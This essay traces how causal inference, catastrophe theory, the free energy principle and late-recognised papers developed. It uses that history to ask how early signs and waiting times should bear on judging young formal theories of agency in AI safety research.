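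Information theory also produced results within years, so computability is not the only example. But Turing and Shannon both made their task easier by leaving out the hardest part of the everyday notion they were formalizing. Turing considered only calculation that requires no insight, and Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A theory of agency can do something similar, as Richens and colleagues did when they ignored what an agent wants and looked only at how often it succeeds. Researchers who hope to predict which goals a network will acquire can't ignore what it wants.

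## Causal inference, which took decades

In 1921 the American geneticist Sewall Wright simplified the problem of causation, as Turing and Shannon later did with their own problems. He showed how to calculate the strength of causes that one already has reason to believe in, without trying to define what a cause is. His method was sound, but most statisticians ignored it for decades, and a central part of the general theory was not complete until 2006.

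Causal inference is the study of how to learn about causes and effects from data. It is closely related to agency, because someone choosing an action has to predict what would happen if she took it, and this can differ from what usually happens when people take it.

### One table with two answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town offers a training course to its 1,000 unemployed residents. People who finished school are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses a similar example without figures.

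| | Trained | Trained who found work | Untrained | Untrained who found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished school | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Left school early | 100 | 50 (50%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 370 (74%) | 500 | 230 (46%) |

Trained people are 28 percentage points more likely to find work than untrained people. But among people with the same schooling, the difference is only 10 points. The other 18 points are due to confounding, which arises here because most of the trained people had finished school.

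If the town trained everyone, 65% would find work, because half of the residents would succeed at a rate of 80% and half at a rate of 50%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do(training)" for such an intervention, to distinguish it from merely observing who enrolled:

P(work | training) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 74%

P(work | do(training)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%

Only the weights differ. Of those who chose to enrol, 80% had finished school, compared with 50% of all residents, and enrolling someone doesn't change her schooling.

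Now suppose the rows instead record whether each person passed a skills exam held after the course, and that the course helps people pass. The numbers can stay the same, but passing the exam is now one way the course leads to work, so we should no longer compare people with the same exam result. If nothing influences both enrolment and employment, training everyone instead of no one would raise employment by the full 28 points.

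The table is the same in both cases, so we cannot calculate from it alone which answer is right. We also need to know which variables influence which.

### Wright's diagrams and Niles's attack

Wright, who worked for the United States Department of Agriculture, drew this extra knowledge as arrows from causes to effects. He gave each arrow a number, called a path coefficient, to measure the strength of the influence. To explain the correlation between two variables, he multiplied the coefficients along each path connecting them and added the products.

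We can apply the rule to the training course, using percentage points where Wright used standard deviations. One path leads directly from training to work and contributes 10 points. The other leads from training back to schooling and then forward to work. Trained people are 60 points more likely to have finished school, and finishing school raises the chance of work by 30 points. The total is therefore

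10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28.

The rule works neatly because the course adds 10 points whatever a person's schooling. Wright assumed additive effects like this throughout, which is why people say he solved the linear case.

Wright had already used the method in 1920 to estimate how much heredity determines the coat pattern of guinea pigs. The other causes he considered were the environment that littermates share and accidents of development. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong 2024) explains how he combined measured correlations between relatives with Mendel's laws of inheritance to get enough equations. In a population that mated at random, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation and accidents of development for 57.5%, which leaves almost nothing for the shared environment. Wright also had a strain bred from brother-sister matings for many generations, so its animals hardly differed in their genes.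 Heredity's share should have been small in that strain, and the method put it at about 3%.

Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University attacked the method in 1922. He was a follower of Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, who had argued that causation is merely the limiting case of perfect correlation. Niles saw no real difference between causation and correlation. He also objected that nobody could draw a true diagram, because it would have to include the causes of the causes and eventually the whole universe.

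Wright replied that he had never claimed to deduce causes from correlations. He said that the method required some prior causal knowledge, and that in practice one could treat a small part of the world separately. He gave no general justification for treating it separately, but Dong explains that later theorists did. It is enough if the outside influences on the different variables are independent of each other. In the training example, they would not be independent if motivated people both enrolled more often and found work more easily, and nobody had recorded motivation. So part of Niles's objection was sound, although he did not put it in this form.

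Another part was a mistake. In his examples, Niles drew the diagrams without arrowheads and derived the wrong equations from them, so the method seemed to give impossible values. He later blamed the draughtsman. Dong doubts this, because the calculations show that Niles did not understand what the arrows were for. The two readings of the employment table differ only in the direction of one arrow, so a diagram without arrowheads lacks the same information as the table.

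### Potential outcomes and graphs

In 1923 the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced a different notation while writing about agricultural experiments. Each plot has two potential outcomes, its yield with a treatment and its yield without the treatment, but we see only one of them. The average causal effect is the average difference between the two outcomes, which for the training course is 65% − 55% = 10 percentage points.

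Neyman used this notation only for experiments. In 1974 the American statistician Donald Rubin extended it to studies in which people choose their own treatment. If A is enrolment, L is schooling and Y(a) is what would happen to a person with enrolment set to a, the condition for calculating the effect as we did above is

A is independent of Y(a), given L.

In words, among people with the same schooling, those who enrol would have had the same prospects as the others.

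Economists took a third route. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo proposed that an economic equation describes a hypothetical experiment, in which someone sets the variables on the right-hand side and observes the one on the left. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold added a way to represent an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes the modern version, in which we replace a variable's equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. To model compulsory training, for example, we delete the equation by which schooling influences enrolment and set enrolment to a fixed value.

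Pearl had meanwhile developed Bayesian networks, graphs of arrows that help a computer reason with probabilities, but he did not yet regard them as a theory of causation. Dong Huanfang (2025), in *The Philosophy of Science in CMU and Pearl's Theory of Causality*, traces Pearl's change of mind to a 1991 congress in Uppsala. The philosopher Peter Spirtes, of Carnegie Mellon University, presented a paper there that translated Strotz and Wold's idea from equations into graphs. Pearl realised that intervening on a variable means deleting the arrows that point to it.

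The main results followed quickly. Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in 1993. In the same year Pearl stated his back-door criterion for using a graph to choose which variables to adjust for. The chosen variables must block every path between the treatment and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment, and none of them may be an effect of the treatment. By this criterion, we should adjust for schooling in the first version of the example but not for the exam in the second.

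Pearl then found three general rules, the do-calculus, for turning statements about interventions into statements about observed probabilities. In 2006 Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved that the rules are complete. If they can't derive the effect of an intervention from a graph and the observed probabilities, no other method can without further assumptions. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta proved the same result independently that year.

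Pearl received the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared half of the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for methods of analysing causal relationships that they had developed in the tradition of Neyman and Rubin.

### What observers could have seen in 1930, 1975 and 1995

We could have judged causal inference by the same four yardsticks as a theory of agency. The counterpart of a test on trained networks is a test on real data whose correct answer we know independently, for example from a randomised experiment.

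| Yardstick | 1930 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontrivial theorems | Few | Few that did without linear effects | Many |
| Surprising consequences | Instrumental variables | Little that was new | Causal direction without experiments |
| Adoption by outsiders | Breeders and a psychologist | Widespread in sociology | Weak among statisticians |
| Tests on real data | Inbred guinea pigs | Rare | Disappointing results for job training |

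An observer in 1930 would have found little evidence that formal causal inference was fruitful. Wright had used path coefficients to work out how mating systems affect genetic variation, but he had justified his rules mostly by intuition. Neyman's paper was in Polish. The most surprising result came from Wright's father, the economist Philip Wright, who in 1928 used instrumental variables to estimate a cause's effect without measuring its confounders.

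Suppose the town has no data on schooling but draws lots to decide whom to invite to the course. An invitation raises enrolment by 20 percentage points and employment by 2. If the invitation can affect employment only through enrolment, enrolling must raise employment by 2/20, or 10 percentage points. The calculation doesn't require data on schooling, because the lottery makes schooling equally common among those invited and those not invited.

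According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), mainly animal breeders used path analysis at first. One of the few early users outside that field was the psychologist Barbara Burks, who applied it in 1928 to compare how strongly parents' intelligence and home environment influence children's IQ. Denis and Legerski (2006), in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, praise her care in pointing out that the method can't itself uncover what is cause and what is effect. They date the start of its next era to almost 30 years later. In the meantime, Wright restated his ideas in *The Method of Path Coefficients* (1934), which mentions that people had misunderstood both the purpose and the procedure.

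By 1975 adoption looked excellent. Hubert Blalock and Otis Dudley Duncan had brought path diagrams into sociology in the 1960s, and Pearl recalls in an interview that the field then grew very quickly. In *The Method of Path Coefficients and OLS Regression*, the statistician Geary (1975) admired the thoroughness of Wright's work and studied how it relates to ordinary regression. Karl Jöreskog's program LISREL could fit path models to data automatically.

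But many of the new users adopted the arithmetic without the causal reasoning behind it. Pearl complains that they forgot what the equations meant and thought they were doing ordinary statistics. By 1987 a leading social scientist was recommending that researchers stop using terms such as "cause and effect". Denis and Legerski reach a similar conclusion, on the grounds that users of path analysis can rarely justify its assumptions. An observer in 1975 who counted users would have greatly overestimated how many people were working on causation, and might also have overlooked Rubin's 1974 paper.

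By 1995 causal inference finally had its theorems, and some of them were surprising. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines showed that one can sometimes infer causes from correlations, which most scientists had learned was impossible. Suppose talent and luck are unrelated, but each is correlated with success. If success influenced talent, luck would normally be correlated with talent too. So, assuming that several influences don't happen to cancel exactly, one can infer without an experiment that success is not a cause of talent or, by the same argument, of luck.

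Statisticians remained unimpressed. In his 1996 lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2009) quotes Terry Speed, a former president of the Biometric Society, who wanted statisticians to treat causality "preferably not at all". *Biometrika* published Pearl's main paper in 1995 only because its editor, Philip Dawid, overruled negative reviewers. Epidemiologists were more welcoming, and by 1999 two of them, Sander Greenland and James Robins, had written an introduction to causal graphs with Pearl.

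The best-known test on real data was discouraging. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tried to recover the effect of a job-training programme, which researchers had already evaluated with a randomised experiment, from non-experimental data with the methods economists used at the time. Many of the estimates were far off. The people in his comparison groups may have differed from the trainees in unrecorded ways, so the result did not refute any theorem, but it gave observers good reason to hesitate before relying on such estimates.

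Adoption was therefore a misleading indicator at all three dates. It was too low in 1930 and 1995, and in 1975 it was high for the wrong reason. The number of theorems was an accurate indicator in 1995 but would have led an earlier observer to give up. The favourable signs in 1930 were the result for the inbred guinea pigs and the instrumental variables trick, which few people noticed.

An observer in the 1920s could also have checked the arguments in the debate between Wright and Niles. By redrawing Niles's diagrams with their arrowheads, the observer would have seen that his counterexamples failed and that his remaining objection was about the choice of diagram. This would have shown only that the method was sound, but it was better evidence than the number of people on each side.

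### Why it took so long

Dong thinks it is too simple to blame Pearson for the delay, and Pearl also doubts that one man could have caused it. Pearson is the obvious person to blame because he edited *Biometrika* until his death in 1936, and Pearl describes him as having exterminated causation from statistics before it could take root. But Wright needed correlation coefficients, which Pearson had helped to develop, and Niles published his attack in *Genetics*, a journal that Pearson did not control.

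Many scientists at the time also thought of cause as in classical physics, where the complete earlier state of a system determines its later state. This notion did not fit Wright's work, because his arrows stand for partial causes, each of which explains some of the variation. Bertrand Russell called the law of causality a relic of a bygone age because he saw no use for it in advanced physics. Dong points out that Russell and others assumed biology needed the same notion of cause as gravitational astronomy.

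Statisticians then found a way to study causes without settling any of this. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher argued that researchers should assign treatments at random, so that confounders affect both groups alike. His argument was so persuasive that experiments became the only accepted source of causal conclusions, and researchers who could not experiment were left without a theory. According to *Statistical science*, William Cochran told the Royal Statistical Society in 1965, 44 years after Wright's paper, that the time was right to develop ideas for observational studies to match those for experiments.

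Pearl's explanation is that the notation was missing. Probability notation can express that mud and rain are correlated, but not that mud does not cause rain. The employment table supports him, because its probabilities are the same whether the rows record schooling or exam results. But Wright had drawn arrows in 1920, so the problem was partly that nobody had turned his drawings into mathematics. Without theorems about the diagrams, a sceptic could regard them as mere illustrations.

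Computers helped to change this, partly because they were fast and partly because they gave researchers a reason to study graphs themselves. Researchers in the 1920s could solve Wright's equations by hand, though slowly, but they had no such reason. Pearl studied graphs in the 1980s to save computation. A complete description of 30 yes-or-no variables requires a probability for each of more than a billion combinations, but if each variable depends directly on at most three others, a graph and 240 probabilities are enough. Much of the mathematics he developed for these graphs later applied to causes.

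### Economists and causal graphs

By the 2000s the theory existed in several forms, and researchers in different fields chose different ones. Epidemiologists often draw graphs, while economists mostly use potential outcomes.

In 2020 Imbens compared the two approaches for economists in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*. He argued that graphs had had little influence on economics largely because their advocates had produced few convincing applications. Most of their examples were invented for illustration, whereas potential-outcome methods had grown out of studies economists already cared about. He added that some assumptions economists rely on are hard to express in a graph.

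One such assumption is monotonicity. In the training course lottery, it means that an invitation wouldn't stop anyone from enrolling. With this assumption, the 10 points we calculated are the average effect on people whose enrolment depends on the invitation, even if the course helps some people more than others. Wang and colleagues agree that one can't state monotonicity directly in a causal graph.

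Pearl sees no such advantage in potential outcomes. He attributes economists' preference to resistance to a new language and loyalty to closed communities, and he complains that few researchers have compared the two methods on the same simple problems. He also thinks hardly anyone can judge without a graph whether enrolment is independent of potential outcomes, so economists tend to assume it is without good reason. Wang and colleagues report that this sometimes happens.

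Some economists have tried to supply the missing applications. An early result of the do-calculus was Pearl's front-door criterion, which can be used to estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder if the cause works entirely through an intermediate step that the confounder doesn't affect. In *The Paper of How* (2024), Marc Bellemare, Jeffrey Bloem and Noah Wexler used it to study whether agreeing to share a ride makes passengers tip less. The intermediate step is whether they end up sharing, which depends largely on whether another passenger happens to be nearby. They present this as the first application to observational data in which the criterion's assumptions plausibly hold. It answers Imbens's criticism, but the 29-year delay after Pearl's paper in *Biometrika* also supports that criticism.

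The different needs of the two fields may explain more than stubbornness or a lack of examples do. An economist who has found a lottery needs only three variables, and a graph of them is almost too simple to be useful. An epidemiologist with dozens of recorded variables has to decide which to adjust for, and the back-door criterion was designed for that decision.

The frameworks also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Pearl calls them logically equivalent, because researchers who start from the same assumptions reach the same results in either. Wang and colleagues show why people still end up with different assumptions. Suppose we describe each resident of the town by seven yes-or-no facts: whether she finished school, whether she would enrol in training if she had finished school and if she had not, and whether she would find work in each of the four combinations of schooling and training.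 There are 2⁷ = 128 possible types of people, so describing a population takes 127 numbers.

Assuming that nothing unrecorded confounds the effect of training reduces the 127 free numbers to 123. Structural equations with independent errors, a standard way to write down the same problem, reduce them to 19. A researcher who chooses this version makes 104 additional assumptions, none of them needed to find the average effect. Even an experiment can't test most of them, because they concern what the same person would do under circumstances that can't occur together. But they sometimes let her answer further questions, such as how much of the effect of training is due to the exam.

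### Muehlhauser's use of the history

In 2013 MIRI published *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, an essay by its then director, Luke Muehlhauser, that presented causal inference as a model for AI safety research. In his account, philosophers wondered for centuries how we learn what causes what. In the 1990s Pearl and others turned the question into mathematics, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data within seconds. He expected the problems of building a friendly AI to move through the same three stages.

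The essay's cartoon showed a philosopher on the left, Pearl in the middle and a software developer on the right. One commenter objected that Wright belonged both in the middle with Pearl and on the right with the engineers, because he had already solved the linear case.

If we include Wright, the history looks less like three stages than like people in several fields working on the same problem, often without knowing of each other. Wright was a biologist with a practical problem, and he developed the mathematics while applying it, without waiting for philosophers to clarify the concept. The philosophical arguments of his day mostly supported his opponents. LISREL was also running about 20 years before Pearl's breakthrough.

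Philosophers contributed, as Muehlhauser would have hoped. Spirtes gave Pearl the idea that an intervention deletes arrows from a causal graph, and Spirtes's group was studying causes while Pearl was still studying probabilities. But Spirtes had taken the idea from two economists and expressed it with graphs that Pearl had developed for computers. The episode is good evidence that philosophers can help build a formal theory, but not that they have to come first.

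Theories of agency also lack some of the checks that kept causal inference going. Wright could test his method on inbred guinea pigs, and later researchers could compare their estimates with randomised experiments. A theorist who wants to understand machines that nobody has built has no such check. Researchers who extract world models from trained networks are more like Wright, because they can compare the result with an environment they know.

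Muehlhauser did not promise quick results. He quoted Nick Bostrom's description of this kind of work as "philosophy with a deadline", and the history gives little reason to expect such work to meet a deadline. Even if we ignore the philosophers, 85 years passed between Wright's paper and the proof that the do-calculus is complete.

He also warned that something can get lost when people turn philosophy into mathematics. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that some very capable thinkers had taken for a perfect theory of learning from experience. LISREL users are another example. They had working equations and software to solve them, but many no longer knew that the equations were about causes.

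## Formal theories that failed, and the bias of remembering successes

Historians have studied the early years of computability theory, information theory and causal inference because all three succeeded. They probably would not have studied a theory that looked equally promising early on but proved fruitless. These three histories therefore can't show how often a promising young theory turns out to be fruitful.

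A critic who replied at length to Altair in *Agent Foundations* objects that people hear about elegant mathematics that later proved useful because such stories are interesting, but never hear about the mathematics in the "dustbin of history". He expects that most pure mathematics will never have a practical use.

An early sign that a theory will be fruitful is weaker evidence the more often failed theories also showed it, and we can't learn how often they did from a history that includes only successes.

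A single case can still refute a general claim. Causal inference shows that a theory can be fruitful even if most statisticians ignore it for decades. A theory that had all the early signs of fruitfulness and then failed would show that those signs don't guarantee success.

### The reply in the forum debate

The commenter aysja accepts the selection effect but replies that the vast majority of experiments are forgotten too. Nobody concludes from this that experimenting is hopeless. aysja adds that base rates don't account for the size of the successes, and credits mathematical and philosophical thinking with many of the most basic concepts in science, from Galileo's instantaneous velocity to Turing machines.

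The critic answers that discarding ideas after an experiment is how science should work. A researcher whose prediction fails has a reason to drop the idea, but a theorist who never compares his theorems with anything can keep proving them. He also says the theories on aysja's list succeeded only because scientists tested and corrected them.

aysja is right that a low success rate doesn't discredit a whole method. But funders still need to know roughly how low the rate is. If a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, it pays to fund attempts when one in 100 succeeds, but not when only one in 10,000 does. The histories give some idea of how valuable the successes were, but not of how many attempts failed.

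### Catastrophe theory

Catastrophe theory had most of the early signs of a great theory. The mathematician René Thom presented it in a 1972 book, and Christopher Zeeman named it. In *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), Zeeman described it as a method for studying sudden changes and thought its most important uses might be in biology and the social sciences.

One of his examples is a dog that is both angry and afraid. The dog will probably attack or flee, and is least likely to stay neutral. Let x measure its behaviour, from retreat (negative) to attack (positive). Let b be its rage minus its fear, and let a be larger the stronger the two emotions are together. In the simplest version of the model, the dog settles where the following function has a minimum, as a ball settles in a hollow:

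V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

The slope of V is zero where x³ − ax − b = 0. If a is 3, this equation has three solutions whenever b is between −2 and 2. V has a local minimum at the outer two and a local maximum at the middle one.

If an attacking dog becomes more and more afraid, its behaviour changes smoothly until b reaches −2 and x has fallen to 1. At that point the upper hollow disappears, x drops to −2, and the dog flees. Reducing its fear slightly won't make it attack again, because the lower hollow lasts until b rises to 2. If a is 0, there is only one hollow, and the dog's behaviour never jumps.

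Thom's main theorem covers systems that settle at the minima of a smooth function and have at most four control factors (the dog has two, rage and fear). It says that sudden changes in these systems follow only seven basic patterns, apart from exceptional cases that the slightest disturbance would destroy. This holds even if nobody knows the equations. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, credits Bernard Malgrange and John Mather with the rigorous proof.

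Researchers soon applied the theory to a wide range of subjects. *Chaos and Complexity Seminar* lists papers by Zeeman on heartbeats, stock exchanges, the stability of ships and disturbances in institutions. Economists and geographers used the theory to model business cycles, the revival of medieval cities and the growth of slums. In 1977 an announcement of one of Zeeman's lectures quoted a description of the theory as the most important development in mathematics since calculus, according to a review by the mathematician Stephen Smale reproduced in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*.

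### The critique of 1977

That same year the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the applications in *Nature*. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) took a model of war by Zeeman and a colleague as typical. They argued that it only restates the fact that sudden changes happen, and that it uses no deep mathematics. They also called Thom's theorem uninformative for applications.

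This last charge is the most damaging, and the dog shows why it is plausible. Thom's theorem describes the surface only near the point where the second hollow first appears, and only up to smooth stretching and bending of the axes. It can't be used to calculate how much fear makes a dog flee. For that, a modeller has to choose a particular surface, and the theorem doesn't help with that choice. The theorem also applies only if the system minimises a function like V. Ships and steel beams minimise their energy, but nobody had shown that dogs or governments minimise any such function.

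When Zeeman did use numbers, the results were sometimes worse. For a model of riots at Gartree Prison in 1972, he measured "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits, and "alienation" by adding up punishment and segregation. Critics called these variables arbitrary and the statistics improper. Rosser, who otherwise defends the theory, mostly agrees.

Zeeman also predicted that, among tropical fish that defend a nest, a fish chasing an intruder will give up farther from the nest than the point where a fleeing fish turns to fight. One could test this in an aquarium, but the rival theory that fish tend to continue what they are doing predicts the same thing.

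Some of the criticism was wrong. Zeeman modelled stock markets as a mixture of traders who know what a share is worth and traders who follow trends, with crashes more likely when the second group grows. Zahler and Sussmann called this unscientific because the trend-followers did not have rational expectations. Rosser points out that economists now use such mixtures routinely, especially since the 1987 crash, when American share prices fell by 22% in one day. Rosser has published catastrophe models himself, so he isn't a neutral judge. And the idea that survived, that a market's stability depends on the balance between the two kinds of traders, doesn't need Thom's theorem.

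Thom eventually agreed with the critics about the theory's practical use, writing in 1983 that their main complaint was "in essence well founded", but he continued to defend it as a way to understand and classify similar situations. In *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), Sussmann had left out nearly all of Thom's applied work, explaining that he held a "Popperian" view of science, on which a theory must risk being refuted. So the two men could agree that the predictions had failed and still disagree about whether the theory had failed.

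### What the four yardsticks would have shown in 1976

| Yardstick | What an observer could see in 1976 | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nontrivial theorems | A deep classification | Still correct and important |
| Surprising consequences | Only seven basic forms | Correct, but the assumptions often fail outside physics |
| Adoption by outsiders | Rapid, in many fields | Many users needed only the picture |
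| Tests on real data | Few outside physics and engineering | Weak in the social sciences |

Catastrophe theory did well on the first three yardsticks, and for mathematics they were accurate. Arnold, Varchenko and Gusein-Zade reported in the 1980s that singularity theory, the field that includes Thom's theorem, was still developing very rapidly. Rosser observes that catastrophe theory's reputation fell less among mathematicians, partly because it had never been as high among them.

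For the social sciences, only the fourth yardstick gave a clear warning. A stricter measure of adoption would also have helped. Few of the people who modeled prisons and cities with folded surfaces had results that depended on Thom's proof, so most of them would not count as users of the theory by the standard proposed earlier.

The theory may still prove useful in biology. Thom had hoped to explain how living things take shape, and biologists now use similar landscapes to describe how unspecialised cells specialise. *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics* (2021) cites Zeeman's work on the classification. *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics* reports two kinds of landscape found in data on developing cells. In one, a signal makes the cells' current hollow disappear, and every cell has to commit to one of two fates. In the other, the signal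 affects which way cells leave the hollow, and so how many take each fate. *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models* applies the approach to single-cell data from the developing nervous system.

These researchers fit their landscapes to measurements of the cells, which is a big improvement on the prison model. They also go beyond Thom's list. *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* explains that in the second kind of landscape, a small change in the signal can redirect the escape route from one hollow to another. No hollow has to appear or disappear, so none of Thom's seven forms describes this change. Catastrophe theory may have become useful to biologists more than 40 years late, but much of the credit belongs to other mathematics.

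### The free energy principle

Researchers still disagree about the free energy principle, a theory of agency that the British neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the mid-2000s. Suppose an animal makes an observation o, which depends on a hidden state s of its surroundings, and let q be its beliefs about s. Its free energy is

F = D(q(s), p(s | o)) − log₂ p(o).

The first term measures how far the animal's beliefs are from those given by Bayes' theorem, and it is never negative. The second, −log₂ p(o), is the surprise of the observation.

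A hare hears a rustle. In its model, a fox is nearby 10% of the time, and the hare hears a rustle 80% of the time if there is a fox and 20% if there isn't. A rustle then has a probability of 26% and a surprise of 1.9 bits. The hare should now believe there is a fox with a probability of 31%. If it is instead 90% sure there is a fox, its free energy is 3.1 bits, and correcting its belief can reduce this only to 1.9 bits. To avoid more surprises, it has to act, perhaps by moving somewhere quieter.

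Friston argues that living things must keep their surprise low over time, because a fish that often finds itself out of water won't survive. Perception and action would then both serve to reduce free energy. He later extends the claim to anything that remains distinct from its surroundings, arguing that it can be described as if it had beliefs about them.

Psychiatrists, roboticists, biologists and philosophers use the free energy principle, and researchers have cited Friston's 2010 review of it thousands of times. Critics say it makes no testable claim of its own. They ask, for example, why animals don't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston and his colleagues answer that animals expect to eat and explore, so a dark room would soon surprise them. This answer is reasonable, but it also illustrates the complaint, because one can explain any behaviour by attributing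 suitable expectations to the animal.

Friston accepts that nobody can refute the free energy principle itself. He compares it to the principle of stationary action in physics, which yields predictions only when combined with a description of a particular system. On this view, researchers should test specific models of how brains reduce free energy. The comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists use the same few descriptions in thousands of experiments, whereas someone who applies the free energy principle often has to choose new expectations for each animal and task.

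In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Karl Friston and two colleagues reported a test of the free energy principle. They stimulated cultured rat neurons with signals that mixed two hidden sources, and the neurons gradually learned to tell the sources apart. A model based on the principle, fitted to the early data, predicted how the connections between neurons would change later. This is better evidence for the principle than its adoption by researchers, although other theories of learning might predict similar changes.

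The mathematics of the free energy principle is also in dispute. In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai published counterexamples to steps in some earlier derivations, and Karl Friston and his colleagues responded by clarifying their assumptions. So the principle's popularity is no better evidence that it is fruitful than catastrophe theory's popularity was in 1976.

### Papers that science recognised late

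The largest studies of slow recognition are about single papers. A sleeping beauty is a paper that hardly anyone cites for years and that then suddenly becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for such papers among 22.4 million publications from the natural and social sciences, going back to 1900. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper stayed below that line:

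B = sum over all years t up to the best year of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in its best year has a B of 90. If it had received two citations in each of the nine years before its best year, B would be 36. Either way, the paper would be in the top 1%.

Ke and colleagues found that papers fall along a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. When they randomly swapped citations between physics papers while respecting the order of publication, no paper had a B above 30. In the real data, a 1951 paper by Clarence Zener reached 1,722. Some papers drew little attention for most of a century, including Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, which was not widely cited until 2002. Among the 1,000 most extreme cases,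 about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other fields. So the people who eventually find a paper useful are often not the ones who were in a position to judge it early.

Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, whereas *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition more or less rare. Anthony van Raan, who coined the term "sleeping beauty", found that about 0.01% of papers qualify, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*. Much of this disagreement is about which papers to count. B can be calculated without a threshold, but, as *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes, one still has to choose a threshold to classify papers.

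Someone with a neglected theory would rather know what share of sleeping papers ever wake. Ke and colleagues can't give that share because they left out the papers that nobody had cited, about 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in the database. Their co-author Filippo Radicchi told Nature (2015) that he would expect a ten-year-old paper without citations to remain uncited forever. Van Raan's earlier work, summarised in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), found that the longer a paper has been in deep sleep, the less likely it is to wake, and that the chance falls rapidly.

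Citations are a poor measure of fruitfulness. Fisher's exact test, a standard statistical method, has a high B, although it was in textbooks long before citations to the original paper took off. Citations from critics count too, so Zahler and Sussmann's critique raised the count for catastrophe theory. Rosser describes the opposite case, a 2003 paper that relies on a result from Thom's book without naming catastrophe theory.

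The measure also depends on who cites the paper. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B for about 850,000 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.09, so papers that scientists recognised late were hardly more likely than others to be recognised late by inventors.

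### A comparison nobody seems to have made

To find out how often unfruitful theories show early signs of fruitfulness, someone would have to choose theories by their early features alone and then see what became of them. Nobody seems to have done this. Alex Altair and Elizabeth, another LessWrong user, have discussed studying how chaos theory developed, partly as a comparison with agent foundations. Elizabeth chose chaos theory because the field is still forming, and accepts the risk that it may not describe anything real. That is a better reason to study a field than its past success, but chaos theory is a single, famous case.

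A list of notorious failures would have the opposite bias. The science writer John Horgan, whom Rosser is replying to, dismissed cybernetics, catastrophe theory, chaos theory and complexity theory as fads. People call a theory a fad only after it has become popular, so a sample of fads would make early adoption look like a worse sign than it is.

A better sample could come from old volumes of *Mathematical Reviews*, which has summarised new mathematical papers since 1940. It could include every paper from 1950 to 1980 that defines an everyday notion exactly and proves a theorem about it. One group of readers would score each theory on the four yardsticks, using only what was in print within five years of the paper. A second group, unaware of those scores, would judge what the theory had achieved after 30 years, separately for mathematics, explanation and engineering.

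Even a sample of 100 theories could be informative. If 16 of 20 fruitful theories and 32 of 80 barren ones had an early following, as in the first invented example, the estimated likelihood ratio would be 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.8. If only one theory in 100 is fruitful, finding 20 fruitful ones would take a sample of about 2,000. The first group could then save work by scoring all the fruitful theories but only a random selection of the others, as epidemiologists do when studying a rare disease.

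## How long a verdict should wait

A historian can judge a theory 30 years after its publication, but the funders of a theory from 2016 have to decide now how much ten years without useful results should count against it. Those ten years should count heavily if fruitful theories usually produce useful results within five years, but very little if they usually take forty.

### Where the clock starts

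How long a theory takes to pay off depends heavily on the date chosen as its start. In causal inference, the proof that the do-calculus is complete came 85 years after Wright's 1921 paper, but only 13 years after Pearl's back-door criterion. In its essay on this history, MIRI dates the start centuries earlier.

The four theories of agency also look old or young depending on the starting point:

| Theory | Informal question | Formal theory | Years since each, in 2026 |
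|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | 1967 (beliefs about far-off digits of π) | 2016 | 59 and 10 |
| Program-reading agents | 1983 (Hofstadter's superrationality) | 2014 | 43 and 12 |
| Power-seeking theorems | 2008 (Omohundro's argument) | 2021 | 18 and 5 |
| World-model theorems | 1991 (Brooks's argument) | 2025 | 35 and 1 |

Even the dates in the third column are debatable. MIRI credits Moshe Tennenholtz with earlier work on program-reading agents, and that theory would be 22 years old if we counted from his 2004 paper.

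Critics will want to count the wait from the informal question, but people can wonder about something for centuries without working on it. Defenders will prefer to count from the mature theory, which people recognise mostly by the results that follow it. Pearl's work of 1993 looks like the beginning of mature causal inference because so many theorems came soon afterwards, so a lag measured from 1993 is bound to be short. And someone whose theory has produced nothing can always say that the mature version is still to come.

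The fairest starting point is probably the first paper that states exact definitions and proves something with them, since anyone can check its date. Whichever rule people choose, they should apply it to both the young theory and the older theories they use to estimate the usual lag.

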